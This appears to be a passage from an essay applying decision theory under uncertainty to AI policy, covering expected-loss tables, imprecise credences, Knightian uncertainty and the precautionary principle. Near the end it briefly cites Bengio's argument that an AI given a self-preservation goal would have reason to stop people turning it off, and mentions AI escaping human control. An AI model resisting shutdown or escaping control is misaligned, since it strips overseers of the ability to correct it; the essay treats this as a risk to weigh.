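A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state that does nothing is at least not coercing anyone. But the law often stops people from imposing risks on others. Someone who keeps explosives in a block of flats can't expect the neighbours to accept his opinion that the explosives are safe. The comparison is imperfect, because reasonable people disagree about whether AI will become so dangerous, but not about whether explosives can explode. So the example shows that doing nothing is not neutral, but not that a ban would be legitimate. If funding and a ban would protect people about equally well, Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is still a good reason to prefer the funding.

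In the example, the objection makes no difference at either pooled credence, because preparing already beats restricting. It would matter to a government whose credence was above 0.69.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the table. They argue that the consequences of each policy, "including inaction", are so uncertain that we often can't tell whether they would be good or bad. This is a strong reason to distrust any single set of numbers. But they also advise governments to choose policies that will do no harm if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. To follow that advice, a government must judge which losses would be small, so it still needs at least a rough version of the table.

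### Present harms, lost benefits and the race

In 2017, Dan Weld worried that talk of superhuman AI would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about the harm it is already doing. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

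This is good evidence against a simple version of Weld's worry, but it concerns readers' attitudes, not budgets. Even if people can worry about two things at once, a ministry that spends money on one can't spend it on the other. If money for testing future models comes from the budget for retraining workers, preparing for high capability harms those workers, and the comparison should include that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about pandemics, which governments already spend too little on preventing. They would welcome fear of AI leading governments to spend more on pandemic prevention, but not to prioritise measures aimed only at AI.

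Delay also harms people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Both concern the use of existing AI, so they are better evidence about the harm of blocking useful products than about the harm of limiting future models. Jones cites a more general result from his earlier work, that a society could reasonably accept quite a large risk from AI if AI also reduced ordinary mortality.

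In the table, these lost benefits make up most of the loss of 55 from restricting AI in the low state. If people would lose only 15, restricting would beat preparing at any credence above 0.2. The government's choice would then depend on how it combined the experts' forecasts. It should restrict AI if it averaged them, which gives 0.24, but only prepare if it pooled their odds, which gives 0.13.

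Planning for high capability could also speed up the race to build it. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Both examples show how easily people can turn a belief in very capable AI into a reason to build it sooner. They don't show that safety research makes anyone race, since Trump might well want to win whatever safety researchers did.

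The table leaves this out, because it assumes that the high state is equally likely whatever the government does. Suppose the chance of the high state is 0.13 if the government carries on, and that preparing raises it to q. The expected loss is then 26 from carrying on and 10 + 50q from preparing, so preparing is worse if q is above 0.32. That means preparing would have to make the high state about two and a half times as likely before it did more harm than good. If the chance were 0.24 to begin with, preparing would have to raise it above 0.76. A programme of safety research and testing seems unlikely to have so large an effect. But a government might also describe a national effort to reach superintelligence before its rivals as preparation, and that could easily make the high state much more likely.

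## Deciding with a range of probabilities instead of one

A government can use a threshold only if it has a credence to compare with it. Alexander's rule in Astral Codex Ten is that total ignorance means 50%. Under that rule, a government with no idea how capable AI will become would have a credence of 0.5 in the high state and, given the losses in the table, should prepare.

But the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided, so a different division can change the policy. Someone who listed nineteen ways for progress to stall and one way for it to continue, and considered all twenty equally likely, would give continued progress a probability of 0.05. At that probability, the government should carry on as usual.

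Even people who agreed on the list could get different answers by measuring the same thing differently. Suppose we know only that the length of the tasks AI can do will double every six months at the fastest and every two years at the slowest. If we spread our belief evenly over the possible doubling times, the chance that doubling takes less than a year is one third. But the same range can be expressed as half a doubling to two doublings a year. If we spread our belief evenly over those rates, the chance of more than one doubling a year is two thirds, though this is the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that the philosopher Jake Chandler used an argument of this kind to show that a single probability function cannot properly express suspended judgement.

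Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, replies that the way we divide up the possibilities already reflects some of our evidence. That may be true of coloured balls in an urn, but AI experts disagree about what kinds of ceiling there are as well as how likely each is. Alexander doesn't rely on the 50% rule for his own forecasts. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% after thinking about it a lot. He is right that anyone who says 1% should give an argument, but anyone who says 50% should give one too if we have some evidence on the subject.

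### Ellsberg's urn and the credal set

A planner can also decline to choose a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that makes this look reasonable. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for blue or yellow.

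No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring red to blue implies that r > b, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

Some economists think that people who choose this way are applying a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet often knows something you don't. Others think the choices are rational and the mistake is to ask for a single probability of blue. They would describe the evidence with a credal set, which contains every probability the evidence allows. For the urn, this set contains every probability of blue from 0 to 2/3, while the probability of red is exactly 1/3.

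The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. The committee believes only what all its members agree on. If the credal set for the high state spans the three experts' credences of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, it contains every credence from 0.02 to 0.60. All the set's members agree that the high state is possible and that its chance is below two in three, but they don't all agree that its chance is above one in ten.

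*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example before arguing against using sets of probabilities. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A probability of 54% that the next thing will be toothpaste seems no better than 18%, and a faster computer wouldn't help you choose between them.

The statistician Peter Walley thought that beliefs based on little evidence should be indeterminate, to reflect the lack of information. The philosopher Isaac Levi considered a precise figure in such cases "unwarranted and arbitrary". The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight, or how much of it there is. If you have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and know nothing about a second coin, the evidence is balanced for both, but you have much more of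 it for the first. A credence of 0.5 in heads for both coins hides this difference, which you can show by using a wider range for the second coin.

Defenders of precise credences reply that the coins differ in how you would respond to new evidence. One more toss would barely change your credence about the familiar coin but could change your credence about the unfamiliar one a lot. This is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin now.

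Levi also argued that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than an average does. Suppose one expert gives a 1/3 chance that current AI methods will stall and a 1/3 chance that investors will lose interest, while another gives 2/3 to each. Both think the two events are independent, so they put the chance of both happening at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to about 0.28. But the average chance of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. Anyone who adopts the averages must therefore treat one event as evidence for the other, though neither expert does. That is sensible for a planner who is unsure which expert is right, since a stall would be evidence for the more pessimistic view, but it describes the experts' own beliefs poorly.

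A wide range of probabilities can come from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of evidence. If one witness tells you that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness tells you that it favours tails, you have plenty of evidence, but it conflicts. Experts on AI are more like these two witnesses than like someone looking at an unfamiliar coin, because they have years of test results but disagree about what the results mean.

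### The decision rules applied to the loss table

A credal set gives each option a range of expected losses, rather than the one that a single credence gives. Each expected loss in the table rises or falls steadily with the credence, so its highest and lowest values are at the two ends of the set.

| | Expected loss at 0.02 | Expected loss at 0.60 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 4 | 120 | 120 |
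| Prepare | 11 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict AI | 54.7 | 46 | 54.7 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst expected result across the set of probabilities. Under this worst-case rule, the government should prepare, because 40 is less than 54.7 and 120. Unlike maximin, which ignores probabilities, this rule takes into account which probabilities the evidence has ruled out.

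The worst-case rule also differs from planning for the upper end of the range, because it judges each option at the credence where that option does worst. For carrying on, that credence is 0.60, but for restricting it is 0.02, where restrictions are most likely to be needless. A government that assumed the high state would restrict AI, because in that state restricting loses 40 and preparing loses 60.

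Levi allowed any option that is best for at least one credence in the set, a condition called E-admissibility, though he let people use their values to narrow the choice further. Carrying on is allowed because it is best for credences below about 0.07, and preparing because it is best from there up to 0.60. Restricting is ruled out because it is best only above 0.69, which is outside the set. So a government that uses E-admissibility alone may either prepare or carry on, and the sceptic and the boldest expert can both say that it chose reasonably.

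A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz mixes the best case with the worst. Let α be the weight that the government puts on the worst case, from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. The scores are

carry on: 120α + 4(1 − α) = 4 + 116α

prepare: 40α + 11(1 − α) = 11 + 29α

restrict: 54.7α + 46(1 − α) = 46 + 8.7α.

A lower score is better. Preparing always scores better than restricting, and it scores better than carrying on when α is above 7/87, or about 0.08, so only a very optimistic government should carry on.

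Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, also describes a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if every credence in the set favours it. By this rule, preparing beats restricting, but neither preparing nor carrying on beats the other. If the government also changes nothing until every credence favours a change, it should carry on.

The same range of credences can therefore lead to preparing or to carrying on, depending on the rule. The choice of rule matters even more when preparing needlessly does more harm. Suppose preparing has to include the licensing system that gives three companies control of the best models, so that the loss from preparing needlessly is 50. A government that averages the experts' credences should still carry on, which is the mildest policy. Under the worst-case rule, carrying on scores 120, preparing 56 and restricting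 54.7, so the government should restrict AI, which is the harshest.

People who say that uncertainty itself requires planning for high capability have usually assumed a cautious decision rule without saying so. Such a rule may be defensible. If very capable AI could do irreversible harm, a government has some reason to care more about the credence that gives the worst expected result than about the others. But opponents of the worst-case rule can point out that it ignores every expected result except the worst, however good the others are. How much caution is right is a value judgement, and experts on AI have no special authority to make it.

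A range can also be too wide to be useful. If every option is best for some credence in the set, E-admissibility rules out nothing. DiGiovanni defends indeterminate beliefs in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) but warns that they might leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have a range of probabilities in place of a single one. He imagines that someone offers you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one right after the other. With bet A, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With bet B, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that you'll be offered both, and you care only about the money. Taking both bets guarantees you $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

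Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 0.6, and Bet B if it is above 0.4. Someone with a single credence would never refuse both, because at least one always looks good. But if your credences range from 0.10 to 0.80, some of them favour each bet and others oppose it. Levi's rule may then allow you to refuse Bet A and, a moment later, Bet B. Levi accepted this result because he saw no duty to rely on the same probability in both choices.

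A ministry can make this mistake more easily than a gambler can. One committee might refuse to fund AI safety research because AI may level off soon, while another refuses to fund ordinary software for hospitals because AI may soon make it obsolete. Each refusal is defensible, but funding both projects might have been better than funding neither, whether AI levels off or becomes highly capable. The ministry could avoid this mistake by considering the two projects together.

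Elga rejects the obvious fix of acting on the midpoint of the range. Someone whose probability of rain ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support an exact price of $45.

But Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the two bets don't refute the worst-case rule. A person who follows the rule can foresee that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. She can also foresee that if she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B, because Bet B on its own might be a bad bet. Her choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes Bet A.

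*Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (Chandler) and *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also defend ranges against Elga. Bradley and Steele argue that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that a rule may legitimately permit her to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if there were no good decision rule, a range might still be the right description of what someone believes. This is a fair reply in a dispute about belief, but it gives little help to a government that has to decide.

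### When learning widens the range

Roger White raised a different problem, called dilation. In his example, he picks a statement you know nothing about, such as a claim in a science you have never studied. He writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He covers the coin's pictures so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5.

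You then see the statement facing up, so the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Since you have no idea whether it is true, your credence in heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if you had seen the denial. So you knew beforehand that looking at the coin would leave you with no idea how it had landed, but you still began with a precise credence in heads.

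Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose two experts each have a credence of 0.20 in the high state and a credence of 0.50 that a new model will pass a test of research skill. One thinks a pass would show real progress, so she would raise her credence in the high state to 0.30 after a pass and lower it to 0.10 after a failure. The other thinks developers train their models specifically for such tests when they have run out of better ideas, so he would lower his to 0.10 after a pass and raise it to 0.30 after a failure. They agree now, but after either result their credences will range from 0.10 to 0.30.

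Under the worst-case rule, this can give a decision-maker a reason to avoid information. For example, a ministry might run a small training scheme that would lose £4,000 in the high state, a loss it could prevent by paying £1,000 now. At a credence of 0.20, its expected loss from doing nothing is £800, so it doesn't pay. After the test, the worst-case expected loss from doing nothing is £1,200, so the ministry will pay the £1,000 whether the model passes or fails. If it looks ahead, it should be willing to spend up to £200 to prevent the test. Elga mentions this kind of result as a drawback of the rule.

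Defenders of credal sets reply that each member of the committee has learned from the evidence in the normal way. The experts always disagreed about the test, and the result only makes their disagreement relevant to the probability of the high state. This explains why the range widens, but not why the ministry should pay to avoid learning the result.

Not everyone accepts the reply. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* argues that White's puzzle defeats Joyce's account of imprecise credences unless its supporters give up the Reflection principle, which says roughly that your credence today should match the one you expect to have later. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether people could avoid or reduce dilation by updating their sets of probabilities differently or by ruling out sets prone to it.

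### Who sets the edges

The edges of the range, 0.02 and 0.60, may seem as falsely exact as 0.24, but their exact values often don't change the decision. Under the worst-case rule, with the losses in the table, the government should prepare whether the upper edge is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.85.

A planner could avoid choosing the ends of the range by using the full range from 0 to 1 to represent complete ignorance. But no ordinary evidence could then narrow the range, so the planner could never learn anything about how far AI will go. By Bayes' theorem, a credence of 0 stays at 0, a credence of 1 stays at 1, and the credences in between still fill the gap after every update.

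Evidence does have an effect when the range runs from 0.02 to 0.60. If a new result multiplied the odds of the high state by four, the range would widen to about 0.075 to 0.86. Even the sceptic would now favour preparing, and the boldest expert would favour restricting AI. Under the worst-case rule, the government would still prepare, but narrowly, with a score of 52.9 against 53.9 for restricting.

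An expert with an extreme view has much more influence on a range than on an average. Suppose a fourth expert joins the panel with a credence of 0.95. The average rises from 0.24 to 0.42, and a government that uses it should still prepare. But the range now extends to 0.95, where preparing has an expected loss of 57.5, so a government that follows the worst-case rule should restrict AI. If governments followed this rule, anyone who wanted a particular policy could get it by joining the panel and naming a large enough number.

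The best protection is to remember that a credal set contains the probabilities that the evidence leaves open, which may differ from the ones people hold. A government should leave out an expert's 0.95 if it depends on a plain mistake, and should include a credence that the evidence allows even if nobody on the panel has proposed it. Someone still has to judge the evidence, which the government hoped to avoid by asking experts. Automatically dropping the most extreme forecasts would be easier, but it would also exclude an expert whose forecast was extreme because she had noticed something the others had missed.

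### Higher stakes and wider ranges

Hill suggests that no single range is right for every purpose. He thinks that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confident we should be in a belief before letting it influence that decision. He first proposed this in *Confidence and decision* (2013), where he imagines a governor who relies on an estimate that a risk is at most one in 100,000 when deciding about a factory. The governor isn't confident enough in such an estimate to rely on it when deciding about genetically modified crops, because the consequences could be much worse.

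Hill represents this with nested ranges of probabilities. A narrow range expresses beliefs that people hold with little confidence, while a wide one expresses only those they are very sure of. He compares the ranges to a scientific community with leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and so on. The whole community agrees on less than its leaders do, but we can be more confident in what it agrees on.

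A government might put the probability of the high state between 0.10 and 0.24 for minor decisions, since those are the lowest and highest figures that the methods of combining the three forecasts produced. It might keep the range from 0.02 to 0.60 for major decisions. If the small training scheme is a minor decision, its worst-case expected loss is 0.24 × £4,000, or £960, so the ministry should not pay £1,000 to prevent the loss. Suppose instead that a national programme, which is a major decision, would lose £4 billion in the high state, and the government could prevent this for £1 billion. The worst-case expected loss is 0.60 × £4 billion, or £2.4 billion, so the government should pay.

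If the government used a single credence or one fixed range, and every pound mattered equally to it, it would have to treat the two cases alike. Hill thinks it can reasonably treat them differently. Many people would bet a dollar, but not their house, on a hunch, and that doesn't seem irrational.

Hill's approach also separates how much someone knows from how cautious they are, which a single range mixes. Suppose Ann uses a range from 0 to 1 for the probability of drawing a black ball from an unfamiliar urn, while Bob uses 0.25 to 0.75. Bob may know more about the urn, or he may just be less cautious, and we can't tell which from the ranges alone. Hill would have experts say how confident they are in each range and leave policymakers to decide how much confidence a decision requires. Climate scientists already report their confidence in ranges. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational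 Policy Making*, cites a 2021 assessment of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The assessment assigned high confidence to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, but only medium confidence to warming being very likely below 5°C.

Hill's idea helps supporters of planning for high capability only if they combine it with a cautious rule, though they may welcome it because the stakes with AI are so high. Under the unanimity rule, the wider range that comes with higher stakes makes it harder for every credence to favour a change. A government that keeps its existing policy until they all do would therefore have less reason to act as the stakes rose. That would suit Narayanan and Kapoor, who want a better justification for a policy when more depends on it.

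### Uncertainty that people leave out of their numbers

People may also disagree about AI because they allow for different kinds of doubt when they state a probability, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Ngo uses the economist Frank Knight's term "Knightian uncertainty" for possible flaws or gaps in your picture of the world that you can't account for directly. In his example, someone two hundred years ago wondering whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have considered every science they knew and still not have thought of computing.

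Some people report what their own model of the future implies, without adjusting for such gaps. Others adjust first and expect everyone else to have done the same. In a typical exchange that Ngo describes, one person says that AI has a 90% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because they see hardly any plausible way to avoid one. The other replies that nobody can predict the future that well. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss why the first person sees so few ways for humanity to survive. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky.

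He advises people to describe their models instead, such as by saying they see few plausible paths to survival, or to make clear that a figure leaves out Knightian uncertainty. Some readers thought he was treating a real dispute as a misunderstanding. One argued that Cowen and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to reason about a new technology, and would have continued to disagree even if Yudkowsky had given a less extreme number.

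Ngo also suggests reporting three figures: the chance that a claim is true, the chance that it is false, and the share that is Knightian uncertainty. These figures give a range of probabilities. If someone gives the high state 10%, the low state 40%, and leaves 50% unassigned, their credence in the high state is between 10% and 60%. Ngo observes that people often add the unassigned part to "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof, which would give 10% here. Someone who says we should expect very capable AI because nobody can rule it out adds the unassigned part to "true" and gets 60%.

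Ngo thinks the unassigned part seldom affects what we should do, because we usually do best to follow the strategy that our actual models support. In the table, he is right for a range from 0.10 to 0.60, since preparing is the best option throughout. But if the person had given the high state only 2% and left 58% unassigned, the range would start at 0.02, where the government should carry on. The two people would then have to settle how to treat what neither of them can foresee.

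## What the precautionary principle requires

Governments often have to decide about dangers that scientists can neither confirm nor rule out. Regulators did not restrict asbestos while nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Under all of them, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat, but they differ greatly in what they require people to do.

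### A threat, some evidence and a response

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the economist Alan Randall's general form of the principle: if the evidence for a threat is stronger than some level E, and the threat is worse than some level T, the response must be stronger than some level R. The rule requires nothing specific until someone sets these levels. It would stop almost everything if E were a bare possibility, T any harm to health and R a ban, but hardly anyone would object to it if E were strong evidence, T human extinction and R a research programme.

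The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

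The Rio version corresponds to the weak reading of the no-consensus argument. It rules out using lack of proof of danger as an excuse for inaction, just as the weak reading rules out assuming that AI will level off. Neither specifies which measures a government should take. The Wingspread version corresponds to the strong reading because it calls for action. Someone who wants to restrict AI because experts disagree about its ceiling needs a version at least as strong as Wingspread, and Rio's wording is too weak.

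The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak version trivial because everyone already complies with it. But some opponents of AI regulation come close to breaking it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts AI's benefits, which he treats as certain, with the lack of consensus that AI poses an existential risk. He would postpone any regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. He also counts the benefits that regulation might destroy, which Rio's reference to cost allows. But if Rio's rule covered AI, he could not use the lack of consensus as a reason to wait.

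### Choosing the best worst case

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle exact by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented loss table, the worst losses are 200 for carrying on, 60 for preparing and 55 for restricting AI, so restriction is the maximin choice. Restricting loses 5 units less than preparing in the worst case, but 45 more if AI levels off. Preparing has a lower expected loss than restricting at every credence in the experts' range, from 0.02 to 0.60. Maximin doesn't take probabilities into account, so restriction would still be its choice if the chance of the high state were one in a million.

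A rival rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same state. If AI levels off, carrying on is best, so preparing has a regret of 10 and restricting has a regret of 55. If AI goes far beyond human experts, restricting is best, so preparing has a regret of 20 and carrying on has a regret of 160. Preparing is the best choice under this rule because its largest regret, 20, is the smallest of the three.

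The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome. He imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die anyway, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Treating the lake could lead to both losses, for a total of 17, so someone following maximin would leave it alone. Someone following minimax regret would treat it, because their regret could be at most 5, compared with 7 if they did nothing and treatment would have saved the lake.

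People who agree that they should be cautious can therefore disagree about whether caution means acting. In AI policy they would also disagree about how far to go, since one rule requires restricting AI and the other requires only preparing for it.

### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a poor rule in general. He would use it only under four conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's work on justice:

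1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The buyer gives up a modest premium, which matters little compared with being ruined.

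AI comes close to meeting the first condition. Forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as guesses. But a government that trusts the range from 0.02 to 0.60 has some idea of the probabilities, and with the losses in the table, that is enough to reject restriction. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a dislike of risk is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, expert disagreement matters less than it seems to, because people can dislike risk even when everyone agrees on the odds.

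The second condition is the hardest to meet. Bengio himself thinks humanity could benefit immensely from advanced AI, especially in health, if people learned to control it and prevent its misuse. A patient whose disease AI might help cure cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. In the table, restricting AI guarantees a loss of no more than 55, but if AI levelled off, preparing instead would avoid 45 of that loss, and a government could hardly be indifferent to a difference that large.

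Measures that sacrifice little meet this condition more easily, since preparing needlessly then loses only 10. But maximin then adds little, because preparing has a lower expected loss than carrying on at any credence above about 0.07. Steel raises this objection to Gardiner's version in general in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that its conditions make the decision so easy that rival rules agree with maximin, and that they give little guidance when the precaution itself involves a large loss.

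The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the second condition differently. He thinks some outcomes are so bad that no gains can outweigh them. If extinction is one of these, a government could care about cures for cancer and still meet the condition. But it would have to give up those cures if doing so reduced the risk of extinction even slightly, and few people would accept that.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but that may not be enough to meet the third condition. Maximin also requires an option that avoids the unacceptable outcome, and no AI policy can guarantee that. Safety research might fail, and one country's restrictions would not bind its rivals. If extinction is possible whatever a government does, all its options have the same worst outcome, and it can't use maximin to choose between them.

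On the fourth condition, Hopster writes that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. Very capable AI meets this condition because of recent progress and because there is no good argument that AI capability must stop at the human level. For a catastrophe to happen, AI would also have to acquire dangerous aims or dangerous users, and people would have to fail to stop it. The philosopher David Resnik would ask for scientific arguments that such a threat is plausible, based for instance on analogy or precedent, but not for a minimum probability. Bengio's arguments probably meet that standard. One is that someone could simply give an AI the goal of preserving itself, which would give it a reason to stop people from turning it off.

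### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects mainly to strong versions of the principle, arguing in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that such a version offers no guidance because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both allowing AI development and banning it. Allowing it might lead to catastrophe, while banning it might delay medicines that would have saved many lives, or leave the technology to a government that ignores the ban.

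Randall replies that this attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Steel found that many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation, or only mild measures such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. He takes the long record of harmful delays as a reason to correct a bias towards waiting, especially when an influential group profits now and the harm is distant or uncertain. Those conditions describe AI quite well. But the record is better evidence for warning labels and safety tests than for a long ban on AI, and such a ban could itself do severe harm.

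The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more formal objection in 2006, when he proved that some versions of the principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) restates the proofs and shows that they need fewer assumptions than Peterson made.

The first version requires rejecting whichever option is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and treating two options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. Suppose that two AI projects, A and B, each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A also has a 90% chance of producing a vaccine and a 9% chance of producing nothing, while B has a 9% chance of producing a vaccine and a 90% chance of producing nothing. Under this version the projects are equally good, but A is plainly better. A defender can avoid this problem by dropping the rule about ties.

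Peterson's second version has no such rule. It applies only when two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, the chances are not negligible, and one chance is sufficiently larger than the other. It then always rules out the riskier option. If a new AI system would raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%, and this counts as a sufficient difference, the principle rules out the system whatever diseases it might cure. This contradicts the idea that a large enough benefit can sometimes make up for an added risk. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also found it difficult to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

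In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) disputes Peterson's argument. According to Stewart, one of Boyer-Kassem's objections is that Peterson wrongly assumes people can compare fatal outcomes with ordinary ones. Steel objects that any exact figure for how much benefit would offset a given risk would be arbitrary. Stewart replies that the contradiction doesn't depend on an exact figure, because it arises as soon as someone accepts the riskier option in a single case.

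The proof shows that anyone who holds an absolute version of the precautionary principle must say that no benefit could justify a significant increase in the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't refute precaution in general. Most people don't think this way about their own deaths, since they travel by car for pleasure. Some may think extinction is different, but they would need to argue for that separately.

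Stewart also considers using precaution only after weighing the trade-offs. A government would first keep every option that is best under at least one credence in its range. In the example, this rules out restriction and leaves carrying on and preparing. The government would then apply maximin to those two, comparing their worst cases, and choose to prepare.

### Steel's answer

Steel tries to save the principle by requiring the response to be in proportion to the threat, which he breaks down into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution if the same version would also recommend against it. Efficiency means that a government should choose the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

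Under one version of the precautionary principle, we should ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. This version can't justify a ban on advanced AI, because it counts against the ban as well as for it. A ban might also lead to irreversible harm, since people could die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Requiring a fixed amount of evidence of harm would not remove the problem, because the evidence that a ban would do harm might meet the same standard.

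A narrower version of the principle might pass if it covered only threats of human extinction for which there is a credible scientific argument. Bengio and others have offered such arguments about AI that escapes human control. Cowen's hope that AI might protect us from other threats to our survival could support a similar argument against a ban, but it would need much more development. Safety research passes more easily than a ban, because it is hard to see how it would cause extinction.

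Which policy is efficient then depends on how much safety the government wants. Suppose it wants to keep the loss in the high state to 60 or less. Both preparing and restricting achieve this, but preparing leads to a smaller loss if AI levels off, so it is the efficient choice. If the government wants to keep the loss to 50, only restricting achieves that. Steel's method stops the principle from contradicting itself, but people who disagree about how much danger is tolerable will still choose different policies.

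### Bengio's demand for strong evidence

In his 2024 essay on arguments against taking AI safety seriously, Bengio applies precaution to the kind of uncertainty that the no-consensus argument starts from. Because the possible harm is so great, he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that most reassuring arguments fall far short. He adds that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, so a government that waits until the danger is certain may act too late.

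Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports this kind of demand. Given the losses in the table, a government should carry on as usual only if the odds against the high-capability state are more than 14 to 1. Disagreement among good experts makes such odds hard, though not impossible, to justify.

The same reasoning requires good evidence before a government restricts AI. Restricting is better than preparing only if the odds in favour of the high state are above 9 to 4. Bengio sometimes goes further than his demand for evidence can justify. He writes that if all countries could cooperate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating uncontrolled human-level AI. He defends slowing down by weighing the two sides, and says it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" if this helps us avoid losing everything. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on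 how much later the cure would come and how much safer we would be, and we can't infer either from a lack of reassuring evidence.

### When precaution becomes Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as if God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics say that warnings of extinction from AI rely on the same reasoning. Bengio replies that the chance isn't small. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5%, which Bengio says is not "Pascal's wager territory". He also says that the losses don't have to be infinite, because AI could do great harm without killing everyone.

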